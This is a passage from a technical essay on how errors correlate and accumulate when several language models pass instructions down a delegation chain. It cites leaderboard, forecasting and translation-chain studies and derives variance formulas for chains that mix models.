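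Most delegation chains copy some parts of a message and transform others. In the storage example, the planner has to turn a request into a plan, but it can copy the 90-day limit and the contracts exception word for word. If a strong model copies them at every layer, k is close to zero for those two conditions, and the worker will probably receive them intact. The interpretation of "significantly" can still move a little closer to the model's default at each layer, so a test that checks only names and numbers would miss the drift.

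## How alike the errors of different models are

Running different models at different layers removes the shared weights, but the models may still share errors for other reasons. Researchers have mostly measured this by giving many models the same questions, so the results don't cover what happens when one layer hands work to the next. The same is true of most of the figures for copies of one model.

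### Ways to compare two models' errors

We learn little about two models' errors from how often they give the same answer. Suppose two models answer four-option questions and err independently, with their wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong options. If each is right half the time, they agree on 33% of the questions. If each is right 90% of the time, they agree on 81%, almost always because both are right.

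A better measure is how often two models chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong. With three wrong options, they would match by chance a third of the time. This measure captures the direction of the errors but not how often the models err together. Most of the experiments on copies correlated correctness instead, which captures how often the models err together but not whether they make the same error. If the answers are numbers, correlating the signed errors captures both direction and frequency, and it comes closest to what matters for a chain.

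The formula for the effective number also applies to a mixture of models, with ρ as the average over all pairs. It is accurate as long as the models' errors have similar variances.

### Hundreds of models on two leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) estimates how agreement on errors varies with what two models have in common. It uses models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford.

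| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Increase if the developer is the same | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Increase if the architecture is the same | 0.08 | – |
| Increase if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The two leaderboards are more alike after correcting for chance agreement, which is lower on the Hugging Face leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the averages are 0.34 and 0.40 (calculated).

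On HELM, accuracy matters far more than a shared developer to how often two models give the same wrong answer. Two models that are both one standard deviation above average in accuracy give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong, even if different companies made them. On Hugging Face, a shared developer and architecture matter more than accuracy. On both, most of the agreement above chance remains when the developers differ.

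Models with different names may be the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A chain that used those two would behave much like a same-model chain.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) ran a small check on newer models, comparing OpenAI's GPT models with three Claude models of different sizes. The two smaller Claude models shared wrong answers with GPT more often than chance would produce. Ding calls this check exploratory.

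### Forecasts of the same events

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the signed errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model gave a probability for each question, and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

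All the events had already happened, so the models could have seen some of the outcomes in training. Spiro marked 27% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models were right with more than 95% confidence. On the other 414 questions, the average correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.77 on the full set, so leaked answers don't explain the result.

A bigger problem is that both errors are calculated from the same outcome. When an event surprises everyone, every forecaster's error moves in the same direction. If two forecasters always said something close to 50%, their errors would have a correlation near 1, even if the small differences in their forecasts were completely independent.

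Subtracting one model's error from another's cancels out the outcome and leaves the difference between their forecasts. Spiro's figures imply that two models' forecasts for the same question typically differed by 25 to 30 percentage points (calculated), which is a large difference for what Spiro calls "a single oracle with noise".

The three models did share one clear bias. On average, each overestimated the chance of a yes by 7 to 14 points. In a chain, a bias like this would add up across layers, whichever of the three models ran at each one.

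In their third experiment, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. The errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. But if the human rating of a résumé was unusually harsh, every model would look too generous on it, which would raise the correlation in the same way as a surprising outcome.

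### Questions that every model gets wrong

Comparing models in pairs doesn't show how often every model in a group gets the same question wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) counted the questions that every model got wrong, using up to 67 models from 21 providers. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Question set | Models | Average ρ between models | Questions all models got wrong |
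|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 67 | 0.53 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 0.27 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| GPQA Diamond (science, multiple choice) | 52 | 0.25 | 0 of 130 |

The programming problems and the science questions have almost the same ρ, but only the programming problems include some that every model failed. On MATH-500, Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the correlations between every pair of models. It predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the actual figure. The counts are small, and the 95% interval for the actual figure runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

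Chen attributes this to a few questions that every model gets wrong, with errors on the rest much less related. Suppose every model fails on the same 5% of questions and errs independently on 20% of the others. Each model then has an error rate of 24%, and ρ is 0.17. Ten such models would all fail together on about 5% of the questions. The beta distribution used earlier, with the same error rate and ρ, puts that share at about 0.2%. A low average correlation therefore doesn't rule out a set of tasks on which every model fails.

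Multiple choice can hide tasks that every model would otherwise fail, because at least one of 52 models will probably guess correctly. Chen tested this by giving the models 79 of the science questions again without the options and having a panel of five models grade the answers. All the models failed on the same 10 questions (12.7%), whereas in multiple-choice form each of the 79 had been answered correctly by at least one model.

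An agent that restates an instruction has no list of options either, so the open-ended results are the better guide to how often all the models would get the same thing wrong. But those results don't show that the models make the same mistake.

### How much mixing raises the effective number

For a mixed chain, the most useful comparison is between copies of one model and different models of similar quality. In Chen's experiment, repeated answers from the best single model had a ρ of 0.80, while six different models with similar accuracy had an average ρ of 0.42. Using different models therefore raises the effective number of independent answers from 1.15 to 1.6 for three answers, and its limit for a large group from 1.25 to 2.4 (calculated). The gap was similar in the prediction-market experiments, with 0.68 for copies and 0.40 for different models.

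Combining three answers from different models was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate, on average, than combining three from the best model. On MATH-500, where ρ between the models was 0.59, the gain was 2 points and not statistically significant.

The models also need to be about equally good. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models of very different quality. On average, a trio's majority vote was 2 points less accurate than its best member on a mix of easier questions and 10 points less accurate on a harder set. Choosing models from different families in this pool barely reduced the correlation. On the easier mix, ρ was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families, and on the harder set it was 0.40 and 0.38.

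*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared teams that ran only Qwen2.5-7B with teams that had equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents. All the models were small, and team members could see one another's answers and revise their own. The effective number here counts how many different answers a team gives, with more weight on common answers.

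| Question set | 30 agents, one model | 30 agents, three models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard (multiple choice) | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| GSM-Hard (mathematics) | 1.79 | 2.25 |
| GPQA Diamond (multiple choice) | 1.15 | 1.27 |

Bertalanič and Fortuna also fitted a curve to estimate the limit for very large teams. They estimate that mixing models raises the limit from 1.2–1.7 to 1.8–2.9, depending on the question set. The mixed teams of 30 fell well short of those limits, so the measured values in the table are a safer guide. Seeing one another's answers also makes agents agree more, so the same three models would probably give more varied answers if they worked separately.

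Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a much larger benefit in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and averaged results over seven question sets. A vote between two agents with different models and different personas was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 65.3% for 16 copies of one model with no personas. With different models but no personas, it took four agents to beat the 16 copies.

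Part of that gain may come from the choice of baseline. The figure for copies is an average over three runs, one for each model, so it includes the weakest model. A mixed team can beat that average without beating 16 copies of the best model.

Yang and colleagues also estimated an effective number from how similar the agents' written reasoning was. On ARC, a set of school science questions, voting teams of identical agents had an effective number of 1.20. Using different models alone raised it to 1.25, using different personas alone raised it to 1.35, and using both raised it to 1.52. But different models alone improved accuracy by 2.5 points, while different personas alone improved it by only 0.2. Personas varied the agents' text but did not make their errors much less alike, so varied wording is a poor sign that errors will cancel.

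### Why separately built programs fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the versions run in parallel and vote on the result. The idea dates from 1978 but was long used mostly in safety-critical systems because it was expensive, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Language models have made it cheap enough that people are trying it again.

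N-version programming relies on separately written versions of a program failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this with 27 independently prepared versions in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that the versions, which came from two universities, were extremely reliable individually. But several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

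Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, says that each version went through a million tests and quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". Their conclusion covers only the program they tested. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

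Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, had already explained how independent teams could produce dependent failures. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a given input. Two teams that work independently both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this is

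E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate at which separately built versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty between inputs. Variance can't be negative, so the actual rate is at least as high as the independent rate, and the two are equal only if every input is equally hard.

The excess of shared failures can be large when failures are rare. Suppose each version fails on 1% of inputs. If every input is equally hard, two versions both fail on 0.01% of inputs. If instead half of all versions fail on each of the hardest 2% of inputs, and none fail on the rest, each version still fails on 1% of inputs, but two versions both fail on 0.5%, 50 times as many. This can happen even if the teams share no code or ideas, as long as they tend to find the same inputs hard. The mathematics is the same for copies of one model whose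 error rate varies between tasks.

Teams that work in different ways may find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extends the model to this case. If method A has difficulty θ_A on an input and method B has θ_B, both versions fail at an average rate of

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two versions then fail together less often than independent ones would.

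Suppose two language models, A and B, receive instructions of which half contain a legal exception and the other half contain a date limit. Model A mishandles 40% of the exceptions but no date limits, and model B mishandles 40% of the date limits but no exceptions, so each errs on 20% of instructions. Two copies of A would both err on 8% of instructions if their errors on exceptions were independent. Two models with the same 20% error rate, but with errors independent across all instructions, would both err on 4%, while A and B would never err on the same instruction.

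Because 2θ_Aθ_B can never exceed θ_A² + θ_B², the rate at which A and B fail together is at most the average of the rates for two copies of A and two copies of B. A and B can still fail together more often than two copies of the better model. Chen measured average correlations between models of 0.25 to 0.59, so today's models tend to fail on the same questions. Getting a negative correlation would probably require choosing or training models to have opposite weaknesses.

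### Where shared errors come from

Some of the measured similarity may come from faulty answer keys, as in the Fermi problems given to copies of one model. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as making the same error. Suppose 3% of four-option questions have a wrong key, and two models err independently, with their wrong answers spread evenly across the options. If each gives the true answer 60% of the time, they agree on 36% of the questions marked wrong for both, close to the 33% expected by chance. If each gives it 90% of the time, they agree on 73%, because most of the questions marked wrong for both have a wrong key.

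Faulty answer keys could therefore explain part of Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models agree more on errors, as well as some of the 17 mathematics problems that all 67 models failed.

There is also a less artificial reason for accurate models to agree more. As models improve, they stop making the errors peculiar to each of them, and the questions they still get wrong may be the ones that are hard for all of them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the same possibility in software, where debugging can make each version of a program more reliable while making the versions less diverse.

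Difficulty explains why models fail on the same questions better than it explains why they choose the same wrong answer. Choosing the same wrong answer requires either a wrong option that tempts most readers or a misconception that the models share, which could come from training on much of the same text. Spiro suggests that the forecasts are correlated because current models have overlapping training data, similar tuning on human feedback, and similar architectures. The experiment can't separate these causes.

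Spiro offers weak evidence that the biases come from human writing. On questions resolved before ChatGPT appeared, the models and human forecasters were most biased on largely the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. That correlation covers only five topics and isn't statistically significant, and for later questions the correlation was −0.28.

Preference tuning made copies of one model more alike in the experiments described earlier. Developers who train for similar preferences might also make their models more alike, but none of the comparisons between different models isolates this effect.

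Overlapping training data should do a lot to make different models misread instructions in the same way, because it affects what they take ordinary words to mean. If a "significant" cut means about a third in most writing about storage, models from different developers may all interpret it that way. Similar tuning could also give them the same habits, such as carrying out an odd request instead of asking about it.

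An instruction with a nested exception is also harder to pass on accurately than a simple one, whichever model reads it. Different models are therefore likely to lose conditions from the same instructions, although they may not distort the wording in the same direction.

A faulty answer key distorts a measurement but doesn't change how models read an instruction. The closest equivalent in a chain is a manager who writes something other than what they meant. If the manager says to keep "contracts" but means every signed document, any careful model will delete the signed letters. Using different models at different layers can't fix that, and a score that compares each layer's output with the text it received wouldn't count it as an error.

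For a mixed chain, it seems reasonable to start by guessing that the correlation between different models' errors is a little over half the correlation between copies of the same model. Chen's experiment and the prediction-market experiments both suggest about that ratio. If copies that restate an instruction have a ρ between 0.3 and 0.8, different models would have a ρ of roughly 0.15 to 0.45. Some pairs of models will fall well outside that range. Both comparisons scored answers only as right or wrong, so they give little information about the direction of the errors.

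## What mixing models across the layers can cancel

A ten-layer chain that alternates two models has 45 pairs of layers. The two layers run different models in 25 of those pairs and the same model in the other 20. Different models' errors are less correlated than copies' errors, so the alternating chain should drift less than a chain of copies. The size of the reduction depends on the correlation between copies, the correlation between different models, and the number of models, K.

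### The variance with K models

Suppose each of K models runs an equal share of the layers, and every layer's error has variance σ². Let ρ_same be the error correlation between two layers that run the same model, and ρ_cross the correlation between two layers that run different ones. If ρ_cross isn't negative, we can split a layer's error on a given task into three uncorrelated parts:

- a bias that all the models share, with variance ρ_cross·σ²
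- a bias peculiar to that layer's model, with variance (ρ_same − ρ_cross)σ²
- sampling noise, with variance (1 − ρ_same)σ²

The shared bias recurs at all n layers, so it adds n²ρ_cross·σ² to the variance of the total error. Each model's peculiar bias recurs at n/K layers and adds (n/K)² times its variance. There are K of these, which together add n²(ρ_same − ρ_cross)σ²/K. The noise is fresh at every layer and adds n(1 − ρ_same)σ². The total is

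nσ²(1 − ρ_same) + n²σ²[ρ_cross + (ρ_same − ρ_cross)/K]

Counting pairs of layers gives the same formula, which also holds when ρ_cross is negative. When K is 1, the formula reduces to the one-model formula.

In the Fermi problems of Fortuna and Bertalanič, for example, the errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.87, and the task-specific biases of two different models had an average correlation of 0.63. Only the bias part of an error can correlate with another model's error, so ρ_cross is about 0.87 × 0.63 = 0.55. The table divides the variance of a ten-layer chain into the three parts, in units of σ².

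| Models | Shared bias | Peculiar biases | Noise | Total | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 32 | 1.3 | 88.3 | 9.4σ |
| 2 | 55 | 16 | 1.3 | 72.3 | 8.5σ |
| 5 | 55 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 62.7 | 7.9σ |
| 10 | 55 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 59.5 | 7.7σ |

With one model at all ten layers, the typical error is 9.4σ, compared with 3.2σ if the layers were independent. Using ten different models closes less than a third of that gap, because mixing models doesn't reduce the bias they share. The second model alone provides about half of the improvement. At four layers, the most that Claude Code allows, the typical error is 3.8σ with one model, 3.4σ with two and 3.3σ with four, compared with 2σ under independence.

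With a fixed number of models, the error still grows linearly in a long chain. The slope is σ times the square root of the bracket in the formula, which here is 0.93σ per layer for one model, 0.84σ for two and 0.74σ for an unlimited number. The error grows with the square root of the chain's length only if every layer uses a new model and ρ_cross is zero. If ten models with unrelated errors share a chain of 100 layers, each model's bias appears in ten layers, and the typical error is 30σ, three times what it would be with 100 unrelated models.

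The order of the models doesn't matter in this formula, so five layers of A followed by five of B does as well as alternating. If correlation fades with distance between layers, alternating is better because it keeps copies of the same model apart. When the models have unequal shares of the layers, the sum of the squared shares replaces 1/K. Replacing one layer out of ten with a different model lowers the typical error only from 9.4σ to 9.1σ.

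Two models with exactly opposite biases would do better than independent layers, because the biases would cancel and leave only the noise, which is 1.1σ after ten layers. The Fermi data contain no such pair. Among the ten models analyzed, the correlation between two models' biases ranged from 0.46 (Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B) to 0.77 (Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B).

### How the answer varies with the measurements

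Faulty reference answers inflate both correlations. When Fortuna and Bertalanič excluded problems with implausible references, the bias share fell to 0.82 and the correlation between models' biases fell to 0.41, which gives a ρ_cross of 0.34. But this may exclude too much, because it also removes any problem where the reference was right and the models were all badly wrong.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) is a larger analysis of the same problems, covering 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. It directly measures the correlation between single answers, which is 0.91 for copies of the same model and 0.59 for different models. An audit flagged possible answer-key errors in only 5.5% of the problems, and removing those problems barely changed the models' average shared error. The uncleaned figures are therefore the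 better guide, although the true values could lie between the cleaned and uncleaned ones.

The next table gives the typical error of a ten-layer chain for each estimate. The two rows just above the independence row use the ranges suggested earlier for chains that restate an instruction.

| Basis | ρ_same | ρ_cross | 1 model | 2 models | 5 models | 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi problems, ten models | 0.87 | 0.55 | 9.4σ | 8.5σ | 7.9σ | 7.7σ |
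| Fermi problems, cleaned references | 0.82 | 0.34 | 9.2σ | 7.7σ | 6.7σ | 6.4σ |
| Fermi problems, 15 models | 0.91 | 0.59 | 9.6σ | 8.7σ | 8.1σ | 7.9σ |
| Restating chain, high guess | 0.80 | 0.45 | 9.1σ | 8.0σ | 7.3σ | 7.1σ |
| Restating chain, low guess | 0.30 | 0.15 | 6.1σ | 5.4σ | 5.0σ | 4.8σ |
| Independence | 0 | 0 | 3.2σ | 3.2σ | 3.2σ | 3.2σ |

In every row but the last, a second model of equal quality reduces the error by about 10% to 15%, and ten models reduce it by 17% to 30%.

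These figures leave out any error that a model makes on every task. If each model has a constant bias, a mixed chain of n layers accumulates n times the average bias, and the biases cancel only if some are positive and others negative. On the Fermi problems, all 15 models in the larger analysis overestimated on average, ten of them by a statistically clear margin. Averaging across the models left a bias as large as a typical model's, whereas 15 unrelated biases would have shrunk by a factor of 3.9.

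### A check against averaged answers

When a team averages n answers, its error is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The formula should therefore also predict how much a team of different models gains over a team of copies of one model, although these teams have no handoffs.

In their first analysis, Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged one estimate from each of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The mean absolute error was 1.45 powers of ten. Teams made up of five copies of one model had an error of 1.79, averaged across the same five models, so mixing reduced the error by 19% (calculated). The formula predicts a reduction of about 16%. The mixed team also beat the best same-model team, which had an error of 1.70.

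The larger analysis is less encouraging. For the five models closest to each other in accuracy, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a mixed team's error was only 6.6% below the average error of the single-model teams, while the formula predicts about 15%. The mixed team wasn't significantly better than the team made up only of its best model. The formula predicts root-mean-square error, while both papers report absolute errors with the extremes capped, so we shouldn't expect the figures to match exactly. The constant biases would also make the real gain smaller than predicted.

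They then tried all 4,928 mixtures of two to five of the 15 models. Almost every mixture beat the average of the single-model teams built from its members, but none significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. Among the five-model mixtures, a team's error had a correlation of 0.98 with its members' average error and −0.10 with how correlated the members' errors were. In this pool, choosing accurate models mattered far more than choosing different ones.

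### What a weaker partner costs

The K-model formula assumes all models err by the same typical amount. Suppose instead that the first model's task-specific bias has typical size s, the second's is r times as large, and the two biases have correlation c. Sampling noise matters little in a long chain, so we can ignore it.

If the first model runs every layer, the typical bias error after n layers is n·s. If the two alternate, each contributes half the layers and the typical error is

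n·s·√(1 + r² + 2cr)/2

Alternating is therefore better than using the first model alone when 1 + r² + 2cr is less than 4, which means

r < √(c² + 3) − c

| Correlation of biases (c) | Reduction in error with an equal partner | Largest r at which alternating helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 1.73 |
| 0.41 | 16% | 1.37 |
| 0.63 | 10% | 1.21 |
| 0.77 | 6% | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 |

The average correlation on the Fermi problems is 0.63. At that level, a partner model makes the chain worse if its bias is more than about 1.2 times as large as the first model's. Even if the two models' biases are uncorrelated, the limit is only about 1.7 times.

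Pairing a model with a weaker but more different one can reduce error as much as pairing it with a stronger, more similar one. The error that remains after averaging 30 copies of a model is a rough measure of its bias. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's first analysis, this error was 1.57 for Qwen3-14B, 1.60 for Qwen3-8B and 1.91 for Mistral-7B. Using this measure, we calculate that alternating Qwen3-8B with Mistral-7B should reduce the error by about 6% compared with Qwen3-8B alone, and alternating the two Qwen models should reduce it by about 5% compared with Qwen3-14B alone. The estimate for the Mistral-7B pairing is probably too favourable, because Mistral-7B also overestimates by an average of 0.71 powers of ten, which would add up along a chain.

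The limit also explains why gpt-oss-20b was hard to beat. Its team had an error of 1.63 in the larger analysis, while the five models of similar accuracy had errors of 2.08 to 2.32, roughly 1.3 to 1.4 times as large.

A weaker second model reduces the error whenever r is below 1/c (1.6 at a correlation of 0.63), as long as it runs a small enough share of the layers. With r at 1.2, alternating the models reduces the error by less than 1%, but using the second model at one layer in four reduces it by 3%. That is a small gain, given that finding the right share would require measuring both models' biases on the actual task.

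### Two models with different defaults

When each layer moves the text towards its model's default, errors shrink as the text approaches that default, and the formulas above no longer apply. With two models, the text moves towards one default and then the other.

Suppose model A moves a message a fraction k_A of the way to its default d_A, and model B moves it k_B of the way to d_B. If both fractions are small, an alternating chain settles close to

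(k_A·d_A + k_B·d_B)/(k_A + k_B)

This is an average of the two models' defaults, weighted by the fraction of the way each model moves the score towards its own default. If A moves the score 10% of the way towards 50 and B moves it 30% of the way towards 80, the formula gives 72.5. The exact score alternates between 71.9 after each A layer and 74.3 after each B layer, both well above the defaults' midpoint of 65.

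The benefit of mixing depends on where the message starts. In the next example, A's default is 30, B's is 70, and both pull by 10%. The table shows the average score after ten layers.

| Starting score | A only | B only | A and B alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 47.4 | 73.5 | 61.1 |
| 50 | 37.0 | 63.0 | 50.7 |
| 20 | 26.5 | 52.6 | 40.2 |

An instruction that starts at 50 stays almost unchanged in the mixed chain because the two models' pulls cancel. The forceful instruction would have changed less with B alone, and the mild one with A alone. Over the three instructions, the typical error is 20.6 points with either model alone and 16.0 with both.

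In all three columns, the 60-point gap between the strongest and mildest instructions shrinks to 21. Each layer multiplies the gap by 1 − k, using the k of the model that runs it, and the models' defaults don't affect the gap. Mixing models therefore changes where the messages end up but doesn't preserve the differences between them. If the second model has a larger k than the first, adding it shrinks those differences faster.

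A second model can also limit a drift that would otherwise continue indefinitely. *Bias and population structure in the actuation of sound change* gives the mathematics for speakers whose pronunciation of a vowel misses its target by an average of λ, in the same direction in every generation. Without a prior, the average pronunciation shifts by λ in every generation. With a prior that pulls each learner a fraction k of the way to a default, it settles λ(1 − k)/k from the default. The same happens in a chain that alternates two models if one adds 2 points of force at each of its layers and the other moves the result 10% of the way to its own default. The chain settles 18 to 20 points above that default, instead of gaining 2 points with every pair of layers.

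### Learners with unequal biases

In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) studied mixed chains in iterated learning, where a learner's prior corresponds to the default. In their first simulation, each learner saw ten sentences, some of which followed a grammatical rule, and then produced ten for the next learner. One group of learners weakly expected 67% of sentences to follow the rule, and the other strongly expected 9%.

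Chains made up of one group settled at that group's expectation. In chains with equal numbers from both groups, 27% of sentences followed the rule after 20 learners, below the average expectation of 38%. With ten sentences, the first group moves 23% of the way to its expectation of 67%, and the second moves 52% of the way to its expectation of 9%. Weighting the two expectations by 23% and 52%, as in the weighted average above, also gives 27% (calculated).

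When only 5% of learners strongly favoured the rule and the other 95% had no preference, almost 80% of the sentences still followed it. In another simulation, half the jurors in a chain ignored the previous juror's vote and the other half largely followed it. The first group alone would have voted for the plaintiff 40% of the time and the second group 67%, but together they did so 43% of the time.

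These results suggest that the model that rewrites most freely determines where a mixed chain settles. A partner that copies faithfully slows the drift, because it leaves the text alone at half the layers, but it hardly changes where the chain settles. If A pulls 1% of the way towards 50 and B pulls 30% of the way towards 80, the chain still settles at about 79.

Longer messages slow the drift too, but they also make the chain settle closer to the default of the group with the narrower prior. In Navarro and colleagues' fourth simulation, two groups had defaults of 0 and 1, and the second group's prior was three times as narrow. By the pull formula, their chain settles at 0.75 if each learner passes on three examples and at 0.88 if each passes on 30 (calculated). More examples weaken both groups' pulls, but the first group's much more.

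The participants who dominate a chain can be right. Navarro and colleagues also asked 320 Americans and Australians who would be prime minister after the 2016 Australian election, giving each a tip from a fictional friend. Most of the Americans followed the tip, while most of the Australians chose Malcolm Turnbull regardless of it. When the researchers assembled chains from these answers, Turnbull became the most common choice even if only about 10% to 20% of the participants were Australian. A stubborn participant who knows the facts improves such a chain. In a delegation chain, though, the right reading of the instruction is whatever the manager meant, so a layer that overrides the text with its own default usually does harm.

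This assumes that the models' defaults differ. On the Fermi problems, all 15 models in the larger analysis overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching from one to the other at about 2 million. For each factor of ten above that point, the estimates fell short by a further factor of 1.6 to 3, depending on the model. If the models in a chain share a default like this, alternating them won't stop the drift towards it. But these models had to estimate an unknown quantity, whereas a layer that receives a number can copy it, so we can't use these figures to predict how strongly a chain would drift.

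### Damage that mixing spreads out

One-sided damage can't cancel, and its expected amount doesn't depend on how correlated the errors are, so mixing models that do equal damage on average doesn't reduce it. If one model does damage twice as often as the other, a chain that alternates between them does damage at the average of their rates, which is worse than using the better model throughout.

Mixing also leaves fewer chains undamaged. With ten copies, a 10% error rate and a ρ of 0.5, the earlier calculation gave 74% undamaged chains. If two such models run five layers each, each model's five layers avoid damage on 79% of tasks. If the tasks that are hard for one model are no more likely to be hard for the other, the whole chain is undamaged on 0.79², or 62%, of tasks. The expected number of errors is the same, but they fall on more tasks. If the manager needs every condition to survive,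 using different models to restate the instruction makes failure more likely, unless one of them loses conditions less often.

### Translation chains with two and three models

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, compared same-model and mixed chains directly. In the main experiments, a model translated an English text into another language and back 100 times, starting each round from the previous round's output. The texts were 100 to 200 words long, and the comparison of one model with two used 150 news articles.

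The researchers broke each English version into small claims and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them against the original, which gave a score from 0 to 1 for how many facts survived. They summarised each chain by its average gradient, a measure of how fast the score falls. The gradient can't be a constant loss per round, because losing 0.035 in each of 100 rounds would add up to 3.5, more than the score's full range. It is more useful for ranking the chains.

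In the two-model chains, the software picked Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B at random for each translation, so the models didn't strictly alternate. The last column is the simple average of the two single-model results.

| Intermediate language | Llama | Mistral | Mixed | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.0055 |
| Thai | 0.018 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.028 |

The mixed chain did no better than Mistral, the worse of the two models, when translating through French. It did slightly better than Mistral through Thai, but much worse than Llama. That slight improvement isn't evidence that errors cancelled, because replacing half of a weak model's translations with a stronger model's should help anyway. Both mixed results are worse than the average of the two models, but the standard errors are about half the size of the gradients, so the gap could be due to chance.

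The chains with more languages are less informative, because most of the information disappeared early. In every round, the text passed through all the listed languages before returning to English.

| Languages besides English | Models | Score after 10 rounds | Score after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, Thai | Llama, Mistral | 0.063 | 0.04 |
| French, Thai | Llama, Mistral, Gemma | 0.075 | 0.04 |
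| French, Thai, Chinese, German | Llama, Mistral | 0.054 | 0.04 |

Adding Gemma-2-9B slowed the loss slightly. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because Gemma is the largest of the three models, which would make the slowing an effect of capability rather than diversity.

Rephrasing is closer to delegation. On 30 news articles, Llama alone preserved the wording and the facts best, followed by Mistral alone. A chain that mixed the two did worse than either, and one that added Gemma did worst. Gemma had helped in the other task, so adding a third model showed no consistent benefit.

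The rephrasing result suggests a possible drawback of mixing that none of the formulas include. A model that repeatedly rewrites its own text may reach a version that it no longer changes much. When Llama translated through French with almost no randomness, its factual score dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stabilised. A second model might keep changing that stable version, and each substantial rewrite could lose more information. This is only a possible explanation, since Mohamed and colleagues didn't test it.

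These results don't rule out cancellation of signed errors, because the factual score mostly records damage in one direction. In one chain through Thai, a lorry driver who received a fine had become a bus by the tenth round, and by the hundredth a small car was receiving compensation. No later translator could have recovered the driver from that text, however different its biases. The two main models also differed in quality by a factor of about two, and all three models are small and from 2023 or 2024. The experiment does show that using different models isn't enough to protect the facts in a long chain.

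### A mixed chain with newer models

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains that used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct on questions from ten fields. They broke each answer into claims and scored how far the claims lacked factual support. In three-agent chains, this hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

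That looks like the opposite of the translation result, but in this set-up every agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, so it could start again from the question instead of relying on the previous agent's version. The improvement might come from rereading the question, which a copy of the first model could also have done. It might also depend on which model came last, since LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination score of the three.

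Factual accuracy fell slightly at the same time, from 0.789 to 0.769. Later agents may have removed or softened doubtful claims and lost some correct ones. In a delegation chain, the same caution could remove the contracts exception along with the details the planner made up.

### A test that would separate diversity from capability

A fair test needs two models, A and B, that do about equally well when each runs a whole chain alone. Matching them on one layer isn't enough, because models that perform similarly at first can differ widely by the end, as GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 did in the experiment by Laban and colleagues.

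The test would pass the same instructions down ten-layer chains of A alone, B alone, and A and B alternating, with some alternating chains starting with A and others with B. Each layer would see only the previous layer's text. The instructions should include a request that varies by degree, such as "cut our storage bill significantly", and fixed conditions, such as the 90-day limit. Readers who haven't seen the original could state what percentage cut each version asks for, which would give a signed error for every layer. The fixed conditions need a separate score because mixing models can't restore them once they are gone.

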